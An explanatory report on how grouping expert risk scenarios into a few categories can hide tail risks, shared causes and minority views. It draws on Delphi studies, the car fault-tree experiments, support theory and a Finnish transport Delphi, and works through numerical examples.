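# What gets lost when expert risk scenarios are clustered into a few categories

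## How scenarios become categories, and three things that can be lost

A risk scenario describes how a particular harm could come about, including its cause, the course of events and the outcome. Governments, companies and researchers collect scenarios from specialists to plan for events that have rarely or never happened, such as a new pandemic, a long power failure or an accident with an unfamiliar technology. One exercise can produce dozens or even thousands of scenarios, and few people can work with a list that long. The organisers therefore usually sort similar scenarios into a few named categories, then report or rate each category as a single item. This sorting is called clustering, whether people do it by judgement, with a coding scheme or with an algorithm. A published set of categories with definitions, often in several levels, is called a taxonomy. The AI Risk Repository, a database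 at MIT, is a large example. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its compilers grouped 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

Grouping scenarios into a few categories is meant to discard information, but it can discard what a planner most needs. It can hide tail risks, which are outcomes with low probability and very high harm. It can also hide cross-cutting mechanisms, which are causes or pathways, such as competitive pressure, that appear in scenarios from several categories. Finally, it can hide minority views, which are scenarios or estimates that only a small share of the experts put forward.

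### Asking the experts

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining judgements from specialists, often in the form of probabilities. Organisations use it when a decision cannot wait for conclusive evidence. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, stresses that the judgements should be carefully reasoned and lie within the expert's own field, and that elicitation should not be treated as a cheap substitute for research. It can also address questions that are not numerical. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* sets out a seven-step procedure that covers where to draw the boundaries of a system and which assumptions to make. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found that almost every choice of method lacked empirical support. Elicitation does, however, have an advantage that matters for clustering,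 because it can record a wide range of opinion before any scenarios are grouped. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which questioned experts about two flame retardants, notes that opinion in such exercises often ranges more widely than in consensus documents, and that points raised by only one or two people are still heard.

The Delphi method is expert elicitation over several anonymous rounds, in which participants see the group's answers and may revise their own. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* (Shang, 2023) recounts that researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, devised it during the Cold War to estimate the likelihood and scale of a Soviet attack. Traditionally, the panellists write down ideas in the first round. The organisers, not the panel, then merge these ideas into a list of statements, which is the clustering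 step relevant to this report. The panellists score the list, and each sees the group's average beside their own answer before scoring again. Two or three rounds are usual. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) cites older comparisons in which Delphi panels usually did better than both the average of separate judgements and unstructured discussion, at least for known quantities and near-term forecasts. For long horizons, it cites the only study Koessler and Schuett could find, in which participants correctly judged, for 14 of 18 scenarios, whether they would occur over 30 years.

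### From a page of text to a line in a table

Suppose a water company asks 100 engineers how a city's supply could fail. One writes half a page about a river flood that cuts power to the pumps. The backup generators don't start because the contractor, who won the maintenance work by bidding lowest, has been skipping the tests. Pressure drops and sewage seeps into the mains. In the worst case, thousands of people die, though she thinks this is very unlikely.

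An analyst first extracts the scenarios, deciding where one ends and the next begins, and what to write down for each. "Flood stops pumps" is a fair extract, but it leaves out the generators, the contractor, the deaths and how likely the engineer thought the scenario was.

The analyst then codes the extract by giving it a label. Many schemes use single-label coding, in which each scenario goes into exactly one category. Koessler and Schuett note that designers of taxonomies typically aim for categories that do not overlap and that together cover every relevant risk. The flood goes under "extreme weather", so nobody who looks under "maintenance", where it would have fit equally well, will find it. Scenarios that fit nowhere else go into a residual category such as "other", and readers learn little about that category except its size.

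*In your own words* (2026) reports that most survey respondents believed their free-text answers held meaningful details that standard categories had not captured. The odds of believing this were twice as high for respondents with racial minority identities as for others, and five times as high for those with gender minority identities. These beliefs do not measure what was actually lost, and belonging to a minority is different from holding a minority view about a risk. Still, the results suggest that the people a category scheme fits worst are the most likely to notice that it misses something.

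The analyst then finds eleven more scenarios about floods and merges all twelve into one entry. If they are true duplicates, nothing of substance is lost, but deciding whether one idea already covers another takes judgement. *Methods and results used in the development of a consensus-driven extension*, which concerns a reporting guideline for clinical trials, reports that a Delphi panel suggested several new items and that none were added to the list. One of the main reasons was that existing items, or modified versions of them, already covered the suggestion. That judgement may well have been right each time, but a panellist who meant something slightly different would find that meaning missing from the list.

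For planning or scoring, the organisers may next choose one scenario to represent the whole category. This can leave out part of the category, as an example in *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) shows. The researchers grouped short texts by algorithm and had a language model write one summary for each group. In one illustration, two customer questions are about booking train tickets and a third is about cancelling a ticket and getting a refund. The summary, "Questions about booking train tickets," omits the third. The researchers regard this as a limit of any method that allows only one prototype per cluster, whether the prototype is a text or a set of numbers. A short list of subtopics would partly fix it. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* raises the same problem in its review of Britain's risk assessment, which uses a "reasonable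 worst-case scenario" to represent each risk. It warns that focusing on one scenario can mask cumulative risk, because a risk may have many variants with quite different likelihoods and impacts, and these may call for different responses.

Rating comes next, and the scale can hide differences that remain. The academy reproduces the matrix from Britain's 2020 National Risk Register, which has five levels of likelihood and five of impact. The highest impact level starts at an indicative 1,000 deaths or £10 billion in economic cost and has no upper limit. The lowest likelihood level covers everything with a chance below 1 in 500 a year. Tail risks fall in these two open-ended levels, so on deaths alone, an event that kills 2,000 people and one that kills two million would get the same impact rating.

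The rating rounds in a Delphi study also influence the experts. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies and found that 81% defined consensus as percentage agreement, generally with a cut-off at 70%, 75% or 80%. Some organisers drop items that fall short. In *Essential competencies for an effective physician-to-physician teleconsultation*, for instance, researchers put six competencies to a second round and discarded those that still had less than 70% agreement. Schifano and Niederberger also describe an experiment by Barrios and colleagues, in which participants were more likely to move towards the group's view once they learned that agreement exceeded 75%. Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026), in *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, add that the panellists who leave between rounds may be the dissenters, so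 agreement could rise without anyone changing their mind. Researchers seldom publish the data needed to check this. To counter the pressure to agree, some organisers circulate only the comments of panellists who rated an item unusually high or low, as *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* mentions. Others use a variant called the policy Delphi, which aims to bring disagreement into the open.

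The last stage is reporting, when someone writes up the categories for people who will read nothing else. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured loss at this stage directly, though for public opinion instead of expert risk work. It had language models summarise large sets of opinions and scored how well each summary represented each contributor. The summaries consistently represented minority opinions worse, both when people described their own view as a minority one and when an algorithm picked out an opinion as unusual in content, such as the remark that tariffs help to restart conversations about race. The smaller size of the minority group explained little of the gap. When the researchers drew random groups in the same proportions, the difference shrank to 0.001 or 0.002 on their scale, less than a tenth of the gap for real minority opinions. Something about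 unusual content, or the way people express it, makes it easier to leave out.

By the end of all this, the engineer's half page has become a line that reads "Flooding: likelihood medium, impact high".

### Why cluster at all

Organisers should probably publish more than they do, but they have good reasons for clustering, the simplest of which is time. An expert who spent one minute on each risk in the AI Risk Repository would need almost 29 hours for all 1,725 risks, but only 24 minutes for the 24 subdomains. Readers are short of time too. The Royal Academy of Engineering found that Britain's local resilience forums, which plan for emergencies in each area, could struggle even to keep up with changes in the national assessment.

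Raw lists also contain many repeats. If forty of the 100 engineers describe the same flood, someone reading the unsorted list sees it forty times and may mistake popularity for importance. Merging removes the repeats, and the organiser can preserve the information about popularity by recording how many engineers described each scenario.

A third benefit is a common vocabulary. Koessler and Schuett argue that managers and researchers in a company need to agree on what counts as a risk before they can deal with it, and that a taxonomy gives them shared terms. A taxonomy can also expose gaps. They cite a grid in which researchers at Google DeepMind crossed the technical sources of an AI system's wrong goals with the possible paths from there to catastrophe. Some cells were empty, which an unsorted list would not have shown. Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that taxonomies take a lot of work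 and are rarely complete, so they advise companies to keep at least two complementary ones for catastrophic risks.

Comparability is perhaps the strongest reason for grouping scenarios. The 2019 edition of the British assessment covered more than 130 risks, from wildfires to cyber attacks, and its users had to divide money and effort among them. Some complained that they were comparing apples and oranges. Scoring each detailed story separately hardly works, however, since, as the academy's reviewers observe, a detailed scenario may be almost certain not to happen in exactly that form. The chance that a particular contractor skips particular tests before a particular flood is close to nil, but an engineer can estimate the chance that some flood stops some pumps, and a budget can depend on that estimate. A category is therefore often the right unit for judging likelihood, and a critic of clustering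 has to show that a particular grouping loses something that matters for a particular decision.

### The three losses in numbers

Small invented examples show how large each loss can be, even when every analyst does the job competently.

The first example is a category of ten scenarios, one of which is rare but extreme (the tail). Nine of them each have a 1% chance of causing 10 units of harm, so each contributes 0.1 units of expected harm (probability times size). The tenth has a 0.01% chance of causing 1,000,000 units and contributes 100, which brings the total to 100.9. A planner who picks a typical or median scenario to represent the category, and counts all ten at its value, gets 1.0 and misses about 99% of the expected harm.

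Averaging can also overstate a category's risk. Suppose the planner averages likelihood and harm separately and then multiplies the results, as users of a two-axis matrix may be tempted to do. The average likelihood is 0.901% and the average harm is 100,009 units, so the product is about 901 per scenario, while the true average is 10.09. This overstates the risk roughly 89 times because it treats the catastrophe as about as likely as the minor scenarios. A category that contains a rare catastrophe can therefore be rated far too low or far too high depending on how the average is calculated, and the final table may not show which method was used.

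Clustering can hide a cross-cutting mechanism, meaning a cause shared by scenarios in different categories. Suppose 100 scenarios are sorted into five categories of 20, and six scenarios in each category involve a contractor who skips tests. That cause appears in 30 scenarios, more than any category contains, yet no category is named for it. An analyst looking for a typical scenario in each category will tend to pick one without it, because 14 of the 20 don't involve skipped tests. Someone who funds work on one category will address 20 scenarios, whereas better supervision of contractors would have affected 30.

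Single-label coding on its own usually hides mechanisms, but coders can easily avoid this by attaching a separate label for the cause and counting it across categories. Causal mapping, which Koessler and Schuett recommend, also shows the links between clusters. A group first clusters events by similarity, then draws arrows to show which events influence which.

A minority view can be lost when organisers keep only the themes that enough experts mention. Suppose 100 experts submit one scenario each, and the organisers keep any theme with at least three mentions. If each expert independently has a 2% chance of submitting a particular theme, it will receive two mentions on average. Under the binomial distribution, it has a 67.7% chance of receiving two or fewer and being left out. This total includes a 13.3% chance that nobody submits the theme and a 54.4% chance that one or two experts submit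 it and the organisers remove it.

The result depends on how rare the view is. If each expert has a 5% chance of mentioning the theme, it disappears about 12% of the time, and if the chance is 1%, it disappears about 92% of the time. Panel size matters as much. Schifano and Niederberger found a median of 31 participants in the first round of a health Delphi. With 31 experts and the same rule, the 2% theme would disappear about 98% of the time. Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, showed how to calculate the sample size in advance. An organiser chooses the rarest theme worth finding, the number of mentions wanted and an acceptable chance of success. An 80% chance of seeing a 10% theme twice requires 29 participants. By the same reasoning, an 80% chance of seeing a 2% theme three times requires 213.

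A threshold like this is defensible because a scenario submitted by only one expert may be a slip or a misreading of the question. But it filters scenarios by how many experts thought of them, which is a poor guide to how likely or harmful they are.

A standard identity in statistics puts the tail and the mechanism in one frame. Let X be a number that belongs to a scenario drawn at random, such as its expected harm, and let C be the scenario's category. Then

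Var(X) = E[Var(X|C)] + Var(E[X|C])

Here Var is the variance (a measure of spread), E is an average, and the upright bar means "given". The total spread equals the average spread inside the categories plus the spread between the category averages. Reporting only the category averages keeps the spread between categories, Var(E[X|C]), and discards the spread inside them.

How much that matters depends on how much of the spread lies within categories rather than between them. Suppose a second category holds ten scenarios that each have an expected harm of exactly 10.09, the same as the average of the ten-scenario category above. The spread between categories is then zero, and all the variance, about 449, lies inside the category with the tail. A reader who saw only the averages would think the two categories were equally harmful. For the shared cause, let X be 1 if a scenario involves the contractor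 and 0 if it does not. Every category then averages 0.3, so the spread between categories is again zero, and knowing a scenario's category doesn't help in guessing whether the contractor is involved. Neither result is unusual, because analysts cluster scenarios by similarity of subject, and there is no reason why scenarios on the same subject should do similar amounts of harm or have the same cause. The identity doesn't cover the loss of the minority view, because a scenario that the organisers have dropped has no value of X.

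### Loss from the summary and loss from the record

A reader can undo some of these losses if the organisers have kept the original scenarios. Anyone with access to them can sort them by cause or look for the worst outcome in each category. If nobody kept the originals, whatever the report omits is permanently lost.

It takes little effort to keep the original responses available behind the categories. *Dynamic Surveys* (2026) describes a survey tool whose report page opens with a ranked list of clusters, each with a title, a description, a score and the distribution of opinion. Readers can open a cluster and form their own view from the individual responses, the answers to follow-up questions, and explanations from respondents whose rankings differed from the group's. The designers chose to lower the scores of themes that few people have ranked so far, so a low place on the list can mean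 either that people thought little of a theme or that hardly anyone has seen it.

Published Delphi studies tend to report less. In 62% of the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed, the researchers did not report how they had analysed the open-ended answers, which is the step that turns scenarios into items. Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024), in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, explain a guideline under which researchers should list every item they changed or removed, with the reason and the point in the process. They add that published examples of exclusions are scarce. The guideline's developers followed their own advice in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, where they name three overlapping items that they combined into two and explain why, so readers can see the merger even if they disagree with it.

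Keeping the original scenarios doesn't help people who can't access them. Britain's full assessment is classified, so most outsiders can't recover what its public summary leaves out. And if experts rate only the categories, there are no ratings of individual scenarios to keep. To learn how likely the engineer's panel thought her flood was, the company would have to call the panel back and ask.

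## A fault tree with missing branches: why a car fails to start

When experts rate categories, the list they work from can change their ratings. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe experiments they had published in 1978 that measured this effect by asking why a car fails to start. When the researchers removed categories from a list, people mostly did not move the missing causes to the residual category, "all other problems".

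### What a fault tree is

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail. An analyst puts the failure at the top, its possible causes on the line below, and the causes of those causes further down. A gate joins each event to the events beneath it. Under an OR gate, any one of the lower events is enough to cause the upper one, while under an AND gate they must all occur. Engineers use the tree to find the smallest combinations of basic faults that would cause the failure, and to calculate how likely the failure is.

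Leaving out a branch lowers the calculated probability, and nothing in the calculation reveals the omission. Suppose an OR gate has six independent causes, each with a 1% chance of occurring. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%. An analyst who thinks of only three of them gets 1 − 0.99³, or about 3.0%.

Separate branches can also hide a shared cause. Suppose a reactor has five cooling systems, each with a 1% chance of failing. An analyst who treats them as independent and joins them with an AND gate will put the chance of losing all five at one in ten billion. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama, that damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the control cables for the safety systems ran too close together. If such a fire has even a one in 10,000 chance of happening, the analyst's estimate is too low by a factor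 of a million. The fire is an example of the cross-cutting mechanism described in the previous section.

Slovic and colleagues stress that choosing the branches of a fault tree is a matter of judgement, even in technical work. They reproduce a tree for a salt mine that stores radioactive waste. Its branches include a meteorite strike, a volcanic eruption and groundwater, which might carry the waste out after accidental drilling or through a badly sealed shaft. A reviewer can examine each of these branches but has no similar way to examine one that was left out.

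### What the students and mechanics estimated

The car tree had six named branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief. Under these were more specific causes, such as lights left on or a flooded carburettor. A seventh branch, "all other problems", listed no specific causes. College students imagined 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because the engine would not start, and estimated how many delays each branch caused. Their estimates had to add up to 100. The instructions warned them that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

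Of these students, 93 saw the full tree, 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Delays from the missing branches belonged under "all other problems", and the researchers could calculate the expected share from the full-tree group's answers. That group attributed 19.5% of delays to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. Students whose tree lacked the first three of these should therefore have attributed the total, 46.8%, to other problems.

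The researchers later repeated the study with professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches.

| Participants | Branches removed | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" in the shortened tree | What "other" should have received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
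| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People assigned most of the missing branches' delays to the branches they could still see. Among students whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. The students' answers were almost exactly what they would have been if they had forgotten the missing branches and scaled up the four remaining lines in proportion. That would give the battery 43.2% and "other" 12.8%, and the students gave "other" 14.0%.

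Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive as the students, but their figures can be read slightly more favorably to the mechanics. Mechanics who saw the full tree assigned 38.1 percentage points to the branches missing from the shortened tree. Mechanics who saw the shortened tree moved 15.5 of those points to "other", or about 41%, while students who saw it moved 6.2 points out of 39.0, or about 16%. The groups of mechanics were small, so some of the difference may be chance, and the mechanics still gave "other" less than half of what it should have received.

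The "should" in these comparisons comes from other participants' answers, which nobody checked against garage records. The experiment therefore shows that similar people gave incompatible answers to the same question, but not which group was closer to the truth. The students with the full tree may have given mischief 5.1% only because the tree listed it.

A second study with students gave the same result. It also found that people who saw a shortened tree judged a failure to start, from any cause, to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did, which may matter more for risk assessment. A short list can lower people's estimate of the total risk as well as distort how they divide it among causes.

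The original paper, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees*, published in 1978 and again in a 2012 collection, also reported that adding detail to the whole tree or only to some branches had small effects on people's estimates. Splitting a branch had a clearer effect. When the researchers presented one branch as two, people gave its contents more weight. An organiser who wants a subject to get proper weight may therefore achieve little by writing a longer description under its heading, but giving it a second heading could raise its rating even if the evidence stays the same.

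### Explanations for the small residual

People may have had good reasons for their answers. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations, which they called availability, ambiguity and credibility.

Availability is the tendency to judge something likely when examples come easily to mind. The words "ignition system" may make a person think of spark plugs, but "all other problems" suggests nothing specific. Ambiguity is uncertainty about where a cause belongs. Someone whose tree has no starting-system branch might reasonably count a corroded starter cable as a battery problem, since the cable connects to the battery. Credibility is trust in whoever drew the tree. If participants assume that a competent designer has included everything important, they can reasonably conclude that "all other problems" accounts for only a small share of failures.

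To separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility, Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the cover story that participants read. They also observed how people came up with causes of a fault and, separately, how they sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad threat to the validity of such estimates. Ambiguity added to the problem wherever the designer could not remove it from the causes or the category names. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, although participants had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like. But a cover story carries fairly little authority, and experts might trust a taxonomy published by a government more.

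The result for ambiguity matters because risk categories are usually vaguer than car parts. The flood in the water company's survey could have gone under "extreme weather" or "maintenance". If an organiser deletes one of these headings, experts may still remember the flood but count it under the other, making that category look more dangerous.

### Support theory and the pull towards equal shares

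A more general account came from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis H rather than an alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that a person can summon for a description. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" cover the same deaths, but the longer description usually gathers more support. Tversky and Koehler call this kind of spelling out "unpacking". Unpacking a hypothesis raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

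Suppose a failure has three possible causes, each with a support of 1. Someone judging one cause against both of the others by name would give it a probability of 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. If the other two are grouped on the form as "something else", their combined support might fall to 1.5, and the named cause would get 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%. Judging each of the three causes this way gives probabilities that add up to 120%. In the theory's terms, such judgements are subadditive, meaning that people judge the whole to be less probable than the sum of its parts. "All other problems" is about as tightly packed as a description can be, so the theory predicts that people will underrate it.

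Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, identified another influence, the number of lines on the form. They proposed that people begin by giving every listed event the same probability, then adjust towards what they believe but don't adjust far enough. The starting point is called the ignorance prior, since an equal split is what a person with no information might choose. The answers then depend on how the organiser has divided up the possibilities, an effect known as partition dependence. A simple version of the idea is

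judged probability = w × (1/K) + (1 − w) × belief

where K is the number of categories and w is the weight a person gives to the equal split. Suppose an engineer believes that floods cause 10% of failures, and that w is 0.3. On a form with four categories she will write 14.5%, because the equal share is 25%. On a form with 20 categories the equal share is only 5%, so she will write 8.5%. Her opinion of floods is the same both times.

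Forgetting and a pull towards equal shares both seem to have contributed to the result of the car experiment. If participants knew nothing about cars and divided the 100 delays evenly, "other" and three of the named branches would together get four sevenths of the delays on the full tree, or 57%. With those three branches removed, "other" would get a quarter, which is 32 points less, even though nobody had forgotten anything. The students' gaps were 33 and 38 points, but they clearly weren't dividing evenly, since those with the full tree gave the battery five times as much as mischief. The pull towards equal shares is therefore too weak to have produced the whole effect. Fox and Clemen argue, conversely, that availability, ambiguity and a wish to please the experimenter cannot fully account for partition dependence.

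The wording of a question can produce partition dependence even without a printed list. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while asking whether the hottest day next week will be Sunday suggests seven. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich reported in 2003 that this kind of rewording shifted people's answers. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans. They judged the replication mostly successful, but the effects were weaker than in the original, so the direction of the bias is better established than its size.

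### How far expertise helps

Knowledge of the subject reduces the error. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject of a fault tree were more accurate and less biased when branches were missing, though they still did not adjust fully. Fox and Clemen likewise found that partition dependence weakened as knowledge of the subject increased. Expertise in probability did not prevent the bias. In the last of their five studies, they found it among leading experts in decision analysis, the field that designs these questionnaires.

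Specialists in rare disasters may not do as well as the mechanics. A mechanic with 15 years in the trade has seen many cars that wouldn't start and has usually found out why, but no specialist in engineered pandemics has seen a comparable number of cases. If knowledge protects people because it gives them real cases to recall, it should protect them least in fields with few cases. This is an inference from the experiments, none of which involved risks of that kind.

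The question format also matters. People in the car experiment had to divide a fixed total, so anything they withheld from "other" went to the remaining categories. The closest parallel is a survey that asks experts to divide the probability of a disaster among several causes and a residual, and the students' 14.0% is worth keeping in mind when reading the "other" answers in surveys of AI catastrophe. If experts rate each category separately, the answers don't have to add up to a fixed total, and the equal share has no obvious meaning. The findings about splitting and shorter lists may still apply. When AI experts rate 24 categories, for example, a subject with several headings has more chances to score highly than a subject with one.

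Online questionnaires may add further errors. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) studied what can happen when experts give their probabilities online or in a workbook instead of in an interview. In their model, an expert's answer is a blend of the underlying belief, the pull of the partition and anchors from earlier questions. The model is meant to estimate these influences so that an analyst can correct for them. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, untrained participants gave a range instead of a single number, and both their lower and upper limits still depended on the partition.

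### Unpacking the residual category

If experts rate "other" too low because it brings nothing to mind, an organiser could ask them to name some of the things it contains before they rate it. Support theory predicts that this will raise the estimate, which is the right direction, but it is hard to know how many things they should name.

Turning the examples into extra lines on the form can push the estimate too high. Suppose an engineer believes that 40% of failures come from causes outside three named categories, and w is still 0.3. With a single line for "other", the pull towards equal shares alone lowers her estimate to 35.5%. If the organiser replaces that line with four specific ones, their total rises to 45.1%, so she overestimates by 5.1 points instead of underestimating by 4.5. The full car tree is itself an unpacked version of the shortened one, so the benchmark of 46.8% may also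 be somewhat too high. Even so, it would have to be far too high for the students' 14.0% to be accurate. Slovic and colleagues also warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more probable, whatever the evidence. They cite the 1970s debate over genetic engineering, in which scientists who had raised remote risks soon regretted doing so.

Prompting can also backfire. In one experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people asked to list more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people asked to list fewer. They found the longer task harder, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that such problems were uncommon. Further experiments suggested that this mainly affects people who know little about the subject, while those who know more rely on the content of what they recall. Asking a panel for ten overlooked risks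 might therefore help its specialists but mislead its generalists.

People sometimes underrate the parts relative to the whole, rather than overrating them. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz identified conditions in which the judged probabilities of all the possibilities add up to less than 100%. Therefore, no fixed correction, such as doubling the probability experts give to "other", can be right for every question.

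It is probably safer to begin by asking how much of the risk lies outside the named categories, then ask for two or three examples and keep a single line for the residual. Because the opening question divides the risk in two, it could pull answers toward 50% and inflate a residual that is really small. To measure how much the list matters, an organiser can repeat the 1978 design by giving random halves of a panel different lists and comparing what they assign to the same set of causes.

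## A Finnish transport Delphi that grouped experts by disagreement

In the car experiment, the researchers fixed the categories before anyone answered. Tapio (2003), in *Disaggregative policy Delphi*, first collected a panel's forecasts about Finnish road transport, then used cluster analysis to group similar forecasts. Each group became a scenario. The method is "disaggregative" because it keeps the answers in separate groups, whereas most Delphi studies combine them into one. This should protect minority views unusually well, provided that the people who hold them neither give in to the majority nor leave the panel before the clustering starts.

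### The transport panel

Tapio worried that futures researchers who choose scenarios by intuition might present their own opinions and oversimplify what the panel said without noticing. Tapio wanted a procedure that stayed closer to the data.

The panellists represented interest groups in the transport sector. Tapio showed them how Finland's GDP, road traffic volume and carbon dioxide emissions from that traffic had developed from 1970 to 1996. The panellists then estimated how all three would develop from 1997 to 2025, once for the future their organisation thought probable and once for the future it preferred. They also gave their reasons and named the policies that would bring each future about. The first round was a fairly open questionnaire and the second a fairly structured interview. Tapio ran the cluster analysis on the numbers alone, then built each scenario by combining a group's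 figures with the arguments its members gave for them.

The analysis produced six clusters. In all six, traffic emitted less carbon dioxide per kilometre, and in five it also grew more slowly than the economy. Since 1970, however, emissions per kilometre had fallen only slightly, and traffic had not grown more slowly than the economy. The groups therefore shared a belief that the future would break with 26 years of data. That belief is easy to miss in scenarios designed to display disagreement, and it may be the assumption that most needed a challenge.

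### How a clustering algorithm joins answers

Hierarchical clustering is a form of cluster analysis that a reader can follow by hand. Schmalz et al. (2020) include it in their method for building scenarios from a Delphi study and advise that projections that split a panel may be valuable results. In an invented example, six panellists forecast the change in traffic and emissions by 2025.

| Panellist | Traffic | Emissions |
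|---|---|---|
| A | +40% | +30% |
| B | +44% | +32% |
| C | +20% | 0% |
| D | +24% | −6% |
| E | +10% | −15% |
| F | −30% | −50% |

The algorithm starts with six groups of one person each and measures the distance between every pair. One simple measure adds the gap between two people's traffic forecasts to the gap between their emissions forecasts. A and B are closest, at 4 + 2 = 6, so they join first. C and D join next, at 10.

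The algorithm now needs a rule for the distance between groups. A common rule, complete linkage, uses the distance between the two members, one from each group, who are furthest apart. E is 25 from C and 23 from D, so E joins them at 25. A and B then join C, D and E at 81, the distance between B and E. F joins last, at 156.

The analyst now picks a cut-off and ignores every merger above it. A cut-off of 15 leaves four groups, 50 leaves three and 100 leaves two. The arithmetic doesn't determine which is right, but the jump from 25 to 81 is a decent reason to stop at three, because the next merger would join people who disagree strongly. Tapio accepts that the number of scenarios remains the researcher's choice, but argues that cluster analysis makes it a well-justified one. The analyst also chooses the distance measure. If one variable ranges much more widely than the others, it will dominate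 the grouping unless the analyst rescales it.

The method preserves an extreme view better than a moderately unusual one. F, the lone dissenter, keeps a separate scenario at any cut-off below 156. But at a cut-off of 100, A and B, who expect emissions to rise by almost a third, share a scenario with E, who expects a fall.

That protection disappears if the organiser decides that one person is too few for a scenario. Dropping F removes that view altogether. Moving F into the nearest group, with C, D and E, changes that group's average emissions forecast from −7% to about −18%. This is lower than C, D or E predicted and far above F's −50%, so the scenario describes a future that none of its four members expects.

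### Consensus, argument and distance

A consensus-seeking Delphi would send all six panellists the medians, with traffic up 22% and emissions down 3%, and invite them to reconsider. If they all moved to those figures, the report would describe a single future in which emissions hardly change, even though two of the six had expected emissions to rise sharply and one had expected them to halve.

Murray Turoff, an American information scientist, had already dropped consensus as the goal when he proposed the policy Delphi in 1970. He wanted to draw out the strongest opposing positions on a policy question so that a decision-maker could see the options and the case for each. Organisers recruit informed advocates of different sides and ask them to rate options on criteria such as desirability and feasibility. They then circulate the reasons behind the disagreements for other participants to criticise.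 The method is still in use, and *The art in policy Delphi practice* (Vicente Oliva, 2026) discusses the decisions its designers face.

In Turoff's policy Delphi, the organiser and the panel work out the main positions through argument, and a reader has to trust their judgement. A reader can check Tapio's groups, because another analyst with the same numbers and settings would get the same ones. But the algorithm uses only the numbers, and Tapio found in his interviews that panellists occasionally based similar forecasts on quite different theories. In the invented panel, C might expect flat emissions because of a recession, and D might expect a small fall because of a fuel tax. Their forecasts are close in the table, but a minister could act only on the fuel tax.

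Later Finnish studies tried to bring the reasons into the analysis. *Integrating qualitative and quantitative information in Delphi processes* (Tapio, Paloniemi and colleagues, 2011) reviewed the pitfalls of combining numbers and arguments in seven disaggregative Delphis from 1999 to 2008. Liimatainen, Kallionpää and colleagues (2014) studied emissions from road freight. They collected qualitative answers in the first round and quantified them in the second, and they also ended with six scenarios, for 2030. Quantifying the reasons makes them easier to compare, but somebody still has to decide which reasons to treat as the same.

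### Whether feedback moves the minority

Clustering can preserve only the disagreement that remains when the analyst runs it. Anonymity should help, and *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) notes that private questionnaires may reduce social pressure. But Nasa and colleagues warn that anonymous panellists can still feel pressure to conform once they see the majority view.

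The most direct evidence comes from a study of Australian rules football forecasts, which could be checked against the match results: *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts* (Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues, 2011). Panellists were more likely to change their forecasts if they were in a minority or had little confidence. Sharing reasons as well as numbers had little effect on the final forecasts, even though more accurate forecasts tended to come with better reasons. If anything, sharing reasons moved people towards the majority, whether or not it was correct.

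In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) asked 252 people, recruited online, ten yes-or-no questions about events in the near future. After each answer, participants saw between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons, making simulated groups of 7 to 19 people. The researchers had collected these answers earlier from 30 people, and deliberately put every participant in the minority by always showing them a set in which two thirds of the answers contradicted their own. Participants could then revise their answer. They changed their minds less often as group size rose from 7 to 10, then more often as it rose to 19.

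The researchers filled the larger groups by repeating the same few reasons, so these groups offered hardly any new arguments. The rise from 10 to 19 therefore seems to come from group size alone. Group size didn't affect whether the changes improved accuracy. Initial confidence didn't predict who changed, although it had mattered in the football study. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed more often. Since nobody was ever in a majority, the experiment can't show how much more readily minorities change than majorities do.

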